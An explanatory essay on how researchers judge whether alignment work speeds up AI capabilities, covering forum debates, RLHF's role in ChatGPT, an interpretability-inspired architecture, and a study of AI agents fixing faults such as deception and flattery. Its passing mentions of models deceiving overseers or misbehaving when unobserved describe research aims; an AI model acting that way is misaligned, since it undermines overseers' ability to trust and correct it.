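# Motivated Reasoning in Judging Whether AI Research Advances Alignment or Capabilities

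## The question and its background

Much of the research meant to make artificial intelligence safe also makes it more powerful. Researchers who worry about the dangers of advanced AI therefore have to judge which effect is larger for each project, including their own. Their salaries, reputations and curiosity usually give them reasons to prefer one answer. People have disagreed for years about how to make this judgement and how far to trust anyone who makes it about their own work. Much of this debate has taken place on internet forums such as LessWrong, where people discuss AI risk.

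A researcher studying a language model, an AI system that produces text, to learn why it sometimes gives deceptive answers might find that a large group of the model's internal components do nearly the same job. The finding might help explain the deceptive answers. An engineer could also use it to build a model that does the same work with much less computing power, then use the freed computing power for a larger model. The researcher can continue the work and publish it, continue it and tell only a few colleagues, or switch to another problem. A paper would bring citations and perhaps a job, and most of its readers would care about the efficiency gain.

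Companies face the same choice. Christopher Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described the company's procedure in a forum comment that others were citing by March 2023. Anthropic did not consider any area of research safe to publish across the board. It weighed each release's expected benefit for safety against the risk of speeding up AI, and it sent difficult cases to a formal review for "infohazards", true information that does harm when it spreads. Olah declined to say in detail what Anthropic thought safe to publish, because he thought doing so would itself be irresponsible. That is a fair reason, but it means outsiders can't check whether the company's judgments favour what it would like to do anyway.

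### The terms

Alignment research is work meant to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend, especially as the systems grow more powerful. Capabilities research is work that makes AI systems able to do more. Alignment research is defined by its aim and capabilities research by its effect, so one project can be both. The researcher with the redundant components is doing alignment research and may be doing capabilities research too. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model, produces many such cases.

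Differential development means choosing work that advances safety more than it advances dangerous capabilities. A project can therefore qualify even if it has some effect on capabilities. Comparing the two effects requires a common measure, which people who use the idea seldom provide.

Motivated reasoning occurs when wanting a particular conclusion affects how a person seeks and weighs evidence, usually without their noticing. It differs from lying. A researcher who wants to publish may look hard for flaws in the argument against publishing, accept the argument for it after one reading, and sincerely report having considered both. The conclusion may be correct, but the researcher's confidence is weak evidence for it, because they would have been just as confident if it were false.

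People worried about AI risk fear that someone will build a system far more capable than humans before anyone knows how to make it pursue intended goals, and that there may be no second attempt. Some of the necessary research has to happen in sequence, so hiring more people later cannot fully make up for lost years. A project that brings dangerous AI closer leaves less time for that research, and people in the field count this acceleration as a harm of the project.

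At a family gathering, a cousin asked Garrett Baker, a safety researcher interested in how AI systems come to have values, how likely it was that AI would kill everyone. Baker, who posts on LessWrong as d0themath, recounted the conversation in *d0themath's shortform*, a running page of brief posts. Baker answered that the chance was about 35% in the next 30 years. When the cousin asked when, Baker mentioned researchers with a good forecasting record whose median estimate was around 2027, and she protested that this was the year she would finish high school. A commenter replied that 2027 was probably those researchers' most likely year and that their median was later.

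### The exchange on the shortform

The clearest statement of the question of motivated reasoning also comes from Baker's shortform. Replies in the thread discuss papers from December 2022 and September 2023, so the argument dates from around 2023. It began with a prediction that Baker made half in jest, to be able to say "I told you so" later. Baker thought that all current attempts at mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a network's internal mechanisms piece by piece, did far more for capabilities than for alignment. Baker thought the same of current work on scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily check) and of anything involving chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

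People often answer this charge by pointing out that capabilities researchers vastly outnumber interpretability researchers, so whatever the smaller group adds must be close to nothing. Baker had heard this argument and did not accept it. To support the prediction, Baker cited a paper that used interpretability findings to build a more capable model, and knew of no paper that had used them to make models safer. Baker also expected that any example people sent in would not carry over to dangerous AI.

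That last expectation deserves scrutiny because it discounts counterevidence before anyone has produced it, as a motivated reasoner on the other side might. Elsewhere, however, Baker did name a counterexample, a technique called activation additions, which steers a model by adding a chosen pattern to its internal signals as it runs.

Another LessWrong user accepted most of the charge. This commenter agreed that understanding how models work inside would help with capabilities, and said it would help with alignment for the same reason. Much of the value for alignment would come from learning what kind of thing a trained model is. It might have a single goal or a bundle of drives that different situations trigger (the "shards" of one theory), or it might be closer to a simulator that can play many characters. Each possibility suggests different dangers and remedies.

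The commenter then turned to worlds in which alignment is hard. In those worlds people die if they do nothing, and the commenter thought it implausible that they could succeed by watching only a model's inputs and outputs. Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting it to lower a measure of its errors, called the loss. The commenter put 75% on the claim that success in hard worlds requires knowing something real about how this process changes the model's thinking. If so, a project should be judged by whether "you are getting the most relevant understanding per unit time", and the mere possibility that it advances capabilities does not settle the matter. The commenter also conceded that motivated reasoning will often lead researchers to believe they are gaining understanding when they are really advancing capabilities, a point that has been remembered longer than the rest of the thread.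 The commenter did not think this made the principle false.

Baker agreed with the principle but said that people are bad at making that calculation, and bad in general at "consciously turning down status". Baker kept pressing the harsher claim because it was "basically true for many". Baker thought most mechanistic interpretability researchers had no particular sub-problem in mind, and instead explored an enormous model, noted whatever looked easy and interesting, and encouraged others to work on that. In Baker's view, they would do much better for alignment if they set out only to distinguish between the rival theories of how models form values, and then stopped. A third participant asked whether this meant that typical projects would mostly yield ways to make models more capable, with little gain in people's ability to direct a model's values, and Baker said it did.

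By this point the two sides disagreed about fewer things than the opening prediction suggests. Both accepted that interpretability can advance capabilities and that the understanding gained can be worth it. Neither trusted researchers' first impressions of their own work. They still disagreed about how often the understanding from real projects justifies advancing capabilities, and about what to tell people who are likely to misjudge this. The thread mixes three questions here, and answering one does not answer the others.

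### What the right calculation is

The commenter judges projects by how much understanding they produce per unit of time. That rate is enough to compare two projects when the total time available is the same under both. If one project also brings dangerous AI closer, it shortens the time left to gain understanding, so a project with a high rate can leave people knowing less at the end. The commenter's wording allows for this, since the criticism was aimed at people who reject a project because it might *possibly* help capabilities. Still, the comparison has to include how much a project shortens the available time, and a rate "per unit time" leaves that out.

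In another shortform post, Baker (d0themath) argued that time is a natural common unit for a project's effects on alignment and capabilities. One can estimate how much the project changes the expected time until people solve alignment and how much it changes the expected time until disaster. Baker's example was the release of an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, that is less capable than the best private models. Baker thought such a release would not move the frontier, though people tend to condemn it as a capabilities advance. Because a good deal of alignment research uses open models, the release might well bring the solution closer by more than it brings disaster closer.

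Someone in the thread objected that the frontier is not the only thing that matters. If the strongest models could already do grave harm, and only their owners' control over access prevented it, then a downloadable model that caught up with them would be dangerous without advancing the state of the art. The method still works if this is right, but one also has to count research that helps downloadable models catch up.

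The calculation also depends on how hard alignment is, since the commenter argued only about worlds where it is hard. Around the time of the comment on publishing, Olah reported that opinion within Anthropic averaged out to a roughly even spread over easy, intermediate and very hard scenarios, with no real empirical evidence yet to shift it. Olah added that a one-in-three chance of the very hard case would be terrifying. Anthropic was then putting more of its research into the easier scenarios, where Olah thought work might raise the odds of a good outcome from, say, 20% to 30%. Mechanistic interpretability was its deliberate bet on the hard scenarios, though Olah acknowledged that it might not succeed in time to matter.

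A deep finding about a model's internals and a few lost months would both matter a lot if alignment is hard, but not much if it is easy, because simple methods would then probably be enough. So the possibility that alignment is hard does little to help the researcher with the redundant components choose, because it raises the stakes on both sides.

### Whether people carry it out honestly

Baker's complaint covers two problems that call for different treatment. One is poor estimation, which leads people to overrate some projects and underrate others, and which better data or practice should help correct. The other is motivated reasoning, in which people who cannot bear to give up status consistently overrate the projects that bring it, and may use better data to make a more convincing excuse.

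The commenter's statement that motivated reasoning "often" deceives people and Baker's that the harsher claim is true for "many" are both impressions of colleagues, and the thread contains no measurement of either. Baker's observation that people hardly ever do the calculation is easier to check. According to Baker, people who compare safety gains with capability gains "just look at vibes", and nobody claims to have estimates in time units, even in private, although the same people gladly share hunches about what AI will look like in five years. Another reply in the d0themath thread urged both the worried and the unworried to put numbers on costs and benefits, for interpretability and several other fields.

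If Baker is right about this, the estimates may be missing because researchers prefer not to know the answer. They may also be missing because they are very hard to make, which Baker concedes for single advances though not for broad research priorities, or because people think they are too dangerous to share, which Baker also mentions. We can't tell which from their absence alone.

Some motives push against doing the research. A critic who has publicly predicted that a field does harm has staked their reputation on the prediction, and belongs to a community where suspicion of capabilities work can earn respect. Baker at least brings that motive into the open by starting with a joke about "I told you so."

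### What rule to follow if they do not

Even if the commenter is right about the calculation and Baker is right about the people, it does not follow that people should try to apply the calculation. Moral philosophers similarly distinguish what makes an act right from the procedure a person should use to decide, and the two can differ when the person is an unreliable judge. For example, a driver who has been drinking may be correct that the trip is safe if he drives well, but he should still hand over the keys.

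Baker's safeguard against motivated reasoning is a presumption against the work, together with a test. Baker argued that researchers who are not tracking whether their current project will reach a very specific milestone necessary for alignment will, by default, end up doing capabilities research. Baker added that passing the test is not sufficient. The test is attractive because a colleague can apply it by asking which milestone the project aims for and how it will get there, without estimating anything in months. In separate comments, Baker recommended aiming interpretability directly at models' values and reporting only results that bear on the problem at hand.

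For the researcher studying deceptive answers, this advice would mean keeping to the question about deception and leaving the redundancy out of the paper unless the explanation needs it. But some findings that matter for alignment will first look like curiosities, and a researcher who follows only planned questions will miss them. Baker admitted that there is a case for exploration, but thought that the usual reasons for it weaken when a discovery can also speed up the danger, and that some things are then better not known. The commenter would presumably tell the same researcher to make the estimate anyway, as carefully as possible. Under Anthropic's procedure, a review would make the estimate, which removes the individual's stake in the answer but leaves the employer's.

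## How alignment research makes AI more capable

To estimate whether a safety project will make AI more powerful, researchers and company reviewers need some idea of how that can happen. Several of the ways are well documented because the people involved have argued about them in public. Most of that argument concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that safety researchers developed at OpenAI and that the company later used to build ChatGPT. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo (2026) charged that alignment researchers had played a major role in advancing AI over the previous decade, with RLHF as a leading example. Ngo saw some of this work firsthand at Google's laboratory DeepMind and then at OpenAI. Paul Christiano (2023), who largely led RLHF's early development, had already defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.

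### From human feedback to ChatGPT

A language model first learns to predict text, which gives it a lot of knowledge but no particular tendency to do what a user asks. In RLHF, people rate or compare samples of the model's output, and a second model learns from their judgments to predict how people would score other samples. The language model then trains to get high scores from the second model, so a modest number of human judgments can steer a large amount of training.

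Christiano wanted to use RLHF for alignment. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people, perhaps with AI helpers, rate a system's actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and to train the system to take the actions they rated highly. He expected problems with the basic version, because consequences are hard to judge and a capable system might behave well until it could gain by behaving badly. Researchers had proposed remedies, such as debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge. But before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training on human judgments was too expensive to be practical, so they weren't interested in its deeper problems. He worked on RLHF partly to change their minds.

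Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. He considered using simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing. The first project, which taught agents simple behaviours in toy environments, went better than expected. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, who favoured debate, started a larger team to apply the method to language models. The team first had to build a good deal of infrastructure for working with language models at scale, and it had its first results in 2019. Christiano took over when Irving left for DeepMind, and a follow-up paper on summarising text refined the method until it seemed ready for production. Some of the team, eventually under Ryan Lowe, then applied it to OpenAI's products, which led to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions.

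By Christiano's own account, the method went from a safety project to a product inside one company, and some of the same people took it from one to the other. Ngo describes a parallel line of work that led to ChatGPT. By 2021 John Schulman, who had been at OpenAI from the beginning and specialised in reinforcement learning, was working on WebGPT, a system that let GPT models browse the internet. Ngo remembers Schulman presenting it as an alignment project, arguing roughly that a model that could look things up would be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined. A commenter who was then on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team recalled telling everyone involved that the argument was obviously bad.

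As Ngo understands it, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, along with techniques from InstructGPT. A researcher from the team described it to him as "WebGPT minus the Web", because OpenAI kept the question-and-answer format and the RLHF and dropped only the unreliable browsing. Ngo's account is second-hand, but Christiano also says Schulman's team built ChatGPT.

The work did benefit safety research. Christiano argues that people can't study how a basic method fails until someone has built it, and that debate and similar proposals need the same ingredients as RLHF. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight, similarly replied to Ngo that if researchers had tried debate first and it had seemed to work, they could not have told whether the debating had helped or just the human labels. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose warnings about AI shaped much of the field, liked the summarisation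 paper because it measured how its method broke down when pushed too hard. Ngo was surprised to learn this and said it moved him somewhat towards thinking RLHF had been a reasonable bet that looked bad only in hindsight.

Most of the benefit of RLHF was supposed to come from follow-up work, but much less of that benefit arrived. Ngo writes that, to a first approximation, the next step never came, and that Anthropic instead handed more and more of the judging to AI systems. Christiano conceded that most follow-up work had not worked that well on GPT-3, and called this the most compelling argument against the impact of the RLHF work. By then RLHF, which was meant to be a stepping stone, was already commercially useful.

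### Building stronger models in order to study them

Language models in 2018 were too weak for much of what the safety researchers wanted to try. Irving later told Sebastian Mallaby, for his book *The Infinity Machine*, that the team had struggled to get models to obey instructions and then decided to "just make the language models stronger". Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that OpenAI wanted a model that people could have a meaningful conversation with about human values. According to Ngo, Amodei justified the move from GPT-2 to the much larger GPT-3 in significant part by saying it would help alignment research, and led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 specialised chips. Ngo understands that Amodei also wanted to widen OpenAI's lead over China.

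Scaling laws are measured regularities in how a model improves as it gets larger and sees more data. According to Anthropic's own history, quoted in the online essay *Just Pivot to AI*, several of the company's future founders worked out these laws in 2019 and, partly because of them, led the effort to train GPT-3. Ngo thinks the scaling-laws paper did a lot to persuade academic researchers that human-level AI was plausible.

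Readers corrected parts of this story. Ngo had cited the scaling-laws paper as an example of Amodei being unwilling to hold back even research that plainly sped up AI. One commenter pointed out that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months, and another had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo answered that he had no inside information and had inferred Amodei's attitude from his position as senior author. He retracted the claim, though he still found it odd that a paper would be published against the wishes of the person who led the work. Christiano also told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2, although Mallaby lists him among those who favoured aggressive scaling. These corrections concern what individuals wanted and don't change the effect of the work.

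Anthropic's first paper used the same reasoning more openly. It described a general-purpose language assistant as a "laboratory for alignment", and argued that researchers had lacked capable general AI systems to study and could now work on alignment directly. Ngo objects that Anthropic was building an assistant, the predecessor of Claude, in order to have one to make safe, rather than making an existing one safer.

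Christiano expects most useful safety work to happen on systems close to being dangerous, because only those can show the failures that matter, such as deceiving their overseers. That premise is sound, but people can use it to justify building one stronger model after another, because a stronger model will always show some failure that a weaker one cannot. Someone who relies on this argument needs to say which failure they want to study and how strong a model has to be to show it.

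DeepMind took up the idea when Irving arrived. According to Ngo, its senior scientists believed that AI would need a body or simulated world to learn from, and they paid little attention to GPT-1 and GPT-2. Mallaby reports that Irving knew OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times the size of GPT-2 and, though he could not say so, urged his new colleagues to do more. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. He then led work on Sparrow, a dialogue model trained with RLHF. The paper's title describes this work as improving "alignment of dialogue agents". Ngo considers Sparrow important for Gemini, Google's commercial model family. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, had expected RLHF to fail because it seemed too easy, but said afterwards, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

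People at DeepMind had another safety argument for this work. They thought speeding up language models would be good because language models were a safer path to powerful AI than agents that learn everything by trial and error. Marks and Christiano still think language models are safer. Ngo replies that anyone who feared trial-and-error learning should have been reluctant to pioneer RLHF, which adds it back. This objection is weaker than it seems, because RLHF adjusts a model that has already learned from human text, which relies on trial and error much less than training an agent from scratch does. Ngo's stronger argument is that language models turned out to be the crucial bottleneck for AI in general. If so, DeepMind's researchers may have been right about which path was safer and still have brought powerful AI sooner.

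### Making a model fit to sell

Marks thinks it is basically inevitable that progress in alignment will help companies sell AI, because many of the most visible faults of AI products are alignment failures, such as ignoring requests, making things up or insulting users. He adds that AI companies still compete on intelligence far more than on anything else.

The test case is ChatGPT, which the bank UBS estimated had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after launch. Christiano wrote that month that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that he was very confused by this, since RLHF was approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano thought it mattered more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to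 ordinary users and made it easy to try, and that the public had not noticed how good GPT-3 already was. He thought the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had trained ChatGPT only on good sample dialogues.

Ngo's best evidence against this is a result OpenAI announced with InstructGPT. The company's labellers preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a rough measure of its size) to that of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Taken at face value, this result means that the training improved the output more than a hundredfold increase in size did.

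The result probably overstates the effect. Beth Barnes, who works on testing AI systems for dangerous abilities, pointed out that OpenAI had trained the small model to please labellers, so using labellers to judge the comparison would favour it. Ngo first replied that this did not change his point much, but later in the thread he accepted that it could bring the hundredfold figure "a long way down".

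It is also unclear which model the small one beat. OpenAI's sentence mentions only a GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters, and Ngo adds in brackets that this model had already had supervised fine-tuning, meaning training on sample answers. His argument needs that addition because InstructGPT's own training included sample answers as well as RLHF. If its rival was plain GPT-3, the result shows what the two together achieved, and would be little evidence for or against Christiano's claim that sample answers alone would have done nearly as well. A labeller's preference also shows only that more of what the small model could do was available to someone who simply asked, not that the model knew more or could solve harder problems.

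The comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* contain two other comparisons. The first is between two OpenAI models: text-davinci-002, which was trained on highly rated sample answers, and text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF and released a few days before ChatGPT. Christiano had seen side-by-side tests that suggested a real but modest improvement. Commenters warned that OpenAI might also have changed other things between the two, such as the underlying data. The second comparison involves Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023, which became notorious for hostile and erratic replies. One commenter treated it as a natural experiment in which a company used the next best alternative to RLHF and ended up with a product it could not sell. Ngo uses it the same way. In that comment, however, the claim that Sydney was trained without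 RLHF was based on an outsider's guess about Microsoft's methods.

None of these comparisons fully isolates the effect of RLHF. Together they are strong evidence that it contributed to ChatGPT's success, but they don't settle whether imitation learning and a good interface alone would have produced a slightly worse but still popular product or an embarrassing one.

### An interpretability finding in a new model design

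Companies put the RLHF technique itself into their products. Interpretability research can also contribute ideas, when someone learns from it how existing models work and uses that knowledge to design a better one. Baker's charge against interpretability depends on this happening, and *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao et al., 2022) provides a case that readers can check.

Nearly all large language models are Transformers, which rely on attention. Attention compares each word, or piece of a word, with every earlier one and copies over what is relevant. This works well, but the amount of computation grows with the square of the text's length. State space models process a text in order while updating a running summary, so their computation grows nearly in proportion to its length. But they were worse at language, and Fu and colleagues wanted to know why.

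Fu and colleagues borrowed an idea from interpretability research. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic had studied induction heads, small circuits inside Transformers that find an earlier occurrence of the current item and predict that whatever came after it will come next. They argued that this ability accounts for most of a Transformer's capacity to learn from examples in its prompt. Fu and colleagues turned the idea into a toy test in which a model sees a special symbol, then a run of letters, then the symbol again, and must name the letter that followed it the first time. They added a similar test, associative recall, in which the model must remember several pairs and return the right partner for a given key.

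Existing state space models did badly on these tests. Fu and colleagues concluded that the models could not remember what came after a particular event or compare items across a text. They designed a new layer, H3, to do both. It chains two state space models, one that holds on to recent items and one that stores information for the rest of the text, and multiplies their outputs with the current input so that matches stand out. The table gives accuracy on the toy tests for two-layer models and perplexity on ordinary web text for twelve-layer models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

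| Model | Induction test | Recall test | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (older state space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | not reported |
| Gated State Spaces (older state space model) | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | not applicable |

Interpretability clearly helped. A test taken from interpretability research exposed the weakness, and a layer designed to pass that test closed most of the gap with Transformers. But interpretability contributed less than a summary of the paper would suggest. The associative recall test originally comes from a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues on memory in neural networks. The structure of H3 is "loosely inspired" by linear attention, an existing form of attention that needs less computation. The speed gains came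 from mathematics and hardware engineering that did not draw on interpretability.

The table gives another reason for caution. The paper's most striking result is that a mostly-H3 model with two attention layers beat a Transformer. But an older state space model that failed the toy tests did almost as well with the same two layers, at 19.8 against 19.6. Passing the tests therefore made very little difference in the version that beat the Transformer, though it made a large difference in models without attention. Of the two older models, the one that did worse on both toy tests did better on real text.

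Fu and colleagues tested their designs in models of up to 2.7 billion parameters, though GPT-3 had reached 175 billion two years earlier. Their paper is good evidence that other people can turn a finding about how models work into a design tool within a year or so. It doesn't show that the finding improved the strongest models.

### AI systems that do alignment research

The newest way alignment research makes AI more capable is by having AI systems do the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, and had them work on ten known faults, including deception, flattery, being tricked into helping with something harmful, and answering confidently without knowing.

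After other agents had surveyed the literature, five AI agents worked on each fault at the same time. Each agent read the survey and the scores so far, chose a method and wrote a short paper describing it. An AI monitor then checked the agent's code. The agent could train a small model for about thirty minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result on three to five tests of the fault. The agent shared its score with the others and started again, for up to 48 hours. Agents were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model or use test data, and the program rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

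For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a further test that the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and the best AI method beat the best human one on all seven faults that their ideas covered. This comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the AI figure is the best of about 150 attempts. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, and starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

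The study did not make a model more capable, and was not meant to. The risk is that people use the same process to make models better at mathematics or programming. They search the literature, propose a training method, write the code, run it and try to improve the score. Chen and colleagues have published their code, and someone who replaced the deception tests with mathematics tests would have a system for capabilities research. Ngo thinks that making models better at alignment research is obviously very similar to making them better at capabilities research. He finds it easy to imagine that if such a programme had existed a few years earlier, it would have produced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

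Defenders reply that an AI may have one of the two skills without the other, and that AI help with alignment could then matter a great deal. Marks favours a plan in which each generation of AI is safe enough to use and useful enough to help make the next one safe. This plan requires AIs that are good at research.

The study itself points to a difficulty for this reply. Chen and colleagues chose faults that public tests can measure, and contrasted them with problems such as scalable oversight, where a flawed human judge might not notice an AI researcher's mistakes. Good tests are plentiful in capabilities research but not in much of the alignment work that people worry about most. Marks himself thinks AI speeds up tasks with checkable answers much more than tasks without them. So tools of this kind may help capabilities research more than the hardest alignment research, even when alignment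 researchers build them for their own use. Still, measurable faults are worth fixing, and the agents did fix them. In an early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 acted as the researcher and trained an unfinished version of Opus 4.8 on only about 2,400 examples. The trained model came close to the released model's scores on the ten faults, though Chen and colleagues caution that this does not amount to overall alignment.

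### How much sooner

In each of these cases, one can trace the influence through people, code or citations. It is much harder to estimate how long the same advances would have taken without the safety researchers, and the harm from acceleration depends on that.

Christiano has estimated one of these effects in units of time, which Baker complained nobody does. In a footnote added long after the original post, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI closer by "a few days". He called this a wild guess, and put himself among the top 100 people speeding up AI in that period but outside the top ten.

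Habryka's estimate sounded far larger. He thought ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, mostly because of RLHF. The gap narrowed when the two compared what they were counting. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so ChatGPT had added 2% to 5%. The reply, evidently from Christiano, was that an increase of that size might bring powerful AI one or two weeks closer, or less than a week if it lasted only a year, and that not releasing ChatGPT at all would probably have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka thought the extra investment did three to five times as much harm as ordinary AI investment, because more of it was aimed directly at general AI. Multiplying that by one or two weeks gives three to ten weeks, which is crude but comparable to Christiano's estimate. Habryka also saw some chance that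 ChatGPT had changed the race between companies in a way that no average captures.

These numbers depend on what would have happened otherwise, and Christiano argues that someone else would have done the work. His example is Schulman, who specialised in reinforcement learning and turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded, and who Christiano thinks would have built something like ChatGPT anyway. Habryka found Schulman a poor example, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have stayed away if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF would speed up commercial AI. Ngo argues more generally that if one safety researcher declined to do the work, the people most likely to do it instead were often other safety researchers, each of whom could also claim that someone else would do it.

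Christiano and Ngo can therefore both be right. If one researcher leaves and a like-minded colleague steps in, the departure changes the date by days. If the whole group had stayed away, the delay could have been much longer. A commenter on Ngo's post, who thought Ngo's picture overstated, still allowed that the safety community might have brought AI forward by as much as two to four years. Against the larger figures, researchers at Google with no connection to alignment invented the Transformer, and Alec Radford's work at OpenAI on training language models by prediction had no connection to it either. (Christiano also argues that some of any delay would have come back later as faster progress, which is a question about the cost of acceleration.)

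The most helpful evidence that RLHF was coming anyway would be a company outside the group of safety researchers that developed it for purely commercial reasons at about the same time. The known early cases are poor evidence of this because OpenAI's programme began with Christiano, DeepMind's Sparrow came from Irving, and Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI. Their common origin shows the safety researchers' influence, but it also means that nobody saw how long everyone else would have taken to develop the method. When Marks asked for a fuller accounting of the good and harm, Ngo replied that it would require evaluating counterfactuals that he did not think anyone could evaluate reliably.

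## Telling alignment research from capabilities research

Nobody can reliably work out how much sooner a project will bring powerful AI, so people usually ask the easier question of what kind of research it is. Grantmakers, employers and workshop organisers ask this too, since they set aside money and places for "alignment" work. Some people sort research by the researcher's goal, and others by the character of the work, by whether companies would pay for it anyway, or by statistics on how models score. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, thinks it is a mistake to sort research on a single scale at all. The approaches are easier to compare when applied to the same two projects: RLHF, as Christiano and colleagues developed it at OpenAI from 2017, and mechanistic interpretability, with the discovery of induction heads as the example.

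Ngo (2024) argues in *Defining alignment research* that the most direct test, sorting projects by their effects, fails. Important discoveries tend to matter in areas nobody foresaw. Physicists who studied the motions of the stars found laws that also govern objects on earth, and Ngo expects breakthroughs in understanding neural networks to be useful in many ways too. Alignment researchers also disagree about which effects are good, because those who think alignment is very hard tend to consider most existing research useless or harmful.

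Ngo's remaining reason is that most machine learning research is neither alignment nor capabilities research. It improves performance on some narrow task and is unlikely to make AI more capable in general, so Ngo calls it applications research. This weakens the argument, which Baker also rejected, that interpretability researchers are too few to matter beside the huge number of capabilities researchers. If many of those supposed capabilities researchers are doing applications research, they outnumber interpretability researchers by much less than it seems.

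### The researcher's goal

A commenter on Ngo's post preferred a simpler definition, in which alignment research mainly aims to make AI aligned and capabilities research mainly aims to make AI more capable. The commenter cared about this because many people think every day about how to design a training run that will produce human-level AI. The commenter wanted them to think instead about what would happen if their colleagues succeeded and used only standard alignment methods.

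By this definition, RLHF was alignment research when Christiano worked on it, but not when a product team used much the same technique to build a chatbot. Whether studying a model's internals counts as alignment research depends on the researcher. Ngo pointed out in the comments that many interpretability researchers just want to know how neural networks work. The commenter accepted this, called such work basic science, and added that it would be better if those people switched to alignment.

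Ngo gave Olah as a counterexample. Ngo thinks Olah has done more than almost anyone else to benefit alignment, and is confident that Olah cares about it. But even after talking with Olah, Ngo could not tell whether Olah's motive was 90% alignment and 10% curiosity or the reverse. Someone who read all of Olah's papers would know even less. Another commenter, evidently Habryka, thought the work was close to irrelevant to alignment and attributed this to Olah's motivation.

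The definition also includes work by people who build stronger models in order to study them. Ngo would bet that part of Anthropic's scaling team, which trains the company's largest models, thinks this way. Their work would count as alignment research because their goal is alignment.

Ngo worried mainly that if funding depended on the definition, grants, mentoring and workshop invitations would go to people who profess the right motives, and that a research community that admits people by their beliefs tends to split into factions. Ngo also thought curiosity about a subject had been one of the best predictors of great discoveries, citing Darwin and Newton. The commenter replied that grantmakers should of course look at whether the proposed research is useful, and that the definition was advice for researchers, who can judge their own motives much more easily than the long-term impact of their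 work.

They can certainly do it more easily, but not necessarily well. A researcher who loves building large models and has come to believe they do it for safety will pass this test sincerely. Honest motives don't settle the matter either, since Christiano's were as good as the commenter could ask for and RLHF still went into a product. The definition serves its original purpose of persuading people who are trying to build human-level AI to work on something else, but it gives little help to someone who already wants to do alignment research and has to choose a project.

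### The character of the work

Ngo proposes looking at the research itself. He argues that two properties should be the main criteria for anyone who wants to prevent misaligned AI.

One distinguishing feature of alignment research is its focus on the worst case. Most machine learning researchers try to improve a model's average performance, whereas alignment researchers mostly want to prevent misbehaviour that may be very rare and may happen mainly when a model predicts that it will go undetected. Ngo compares this with computer security. In principle every software engineer could build secure systems, but in practice doing so takes different skills and rarely happens unless it is some team's main job.

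The other property is a scientific approach, which means trying to understand how a system works as well as trying to make it work. Ngo narrows this, because plenty of scientific work on training methods mainly helps people design better training methods. He wants researchers to study a model's cognition, meaning what goes on inside it, and borrows a distinction from psychology. Behaviourists in the mid-twentieth century thought they could study only what animals and people did, while cognitivists also studied the mental processes behind the behaviour. Ngo thinks most machine learning researchers today are behaviourists about AI, and that this approach will work badly once models behave consistently across many tasks.

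He puts the two properties together in a table, with typical examples of each kind of work:

| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Scaling | RLHF | Adversarial robustness |
| Behaviourist science | Optimisation science | Scalable oversight | AI control |
| Cognitivist science | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

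Scaling means making models larger. Adversarial robustness means resisting deliberate attempts to make a model fail. AI control means preventing harm even from a model that may be misaligned, and agent foundations is the theory of what goal-directed systems are. Ngo calls work near the bottom right alignment research and work near the top left capabilities research, with a spectrum between them.

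RLHF is therefore next to scaling in the table, and mechanistic interpretability is next to agent foundations. This classification is clear, and it reverses the one that Christiano's goals would give for RLHF. Classifying papers this way is also practical, because someone can place a paper in the table by reading it, without knowing anything about who wrote it.

But the table classifies research by how people do it, and the effects of research depend on what other people do with it. Olsson and colleagues' work on induction heads belongs in the mechanistic interpretability cell, yet it helped Fu and colleagues design H3. Agent foundations research is in the most alignment-like corner, but Ngo himself mentions that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) kept its research in this area secret because it thought the work might advance capabilities.

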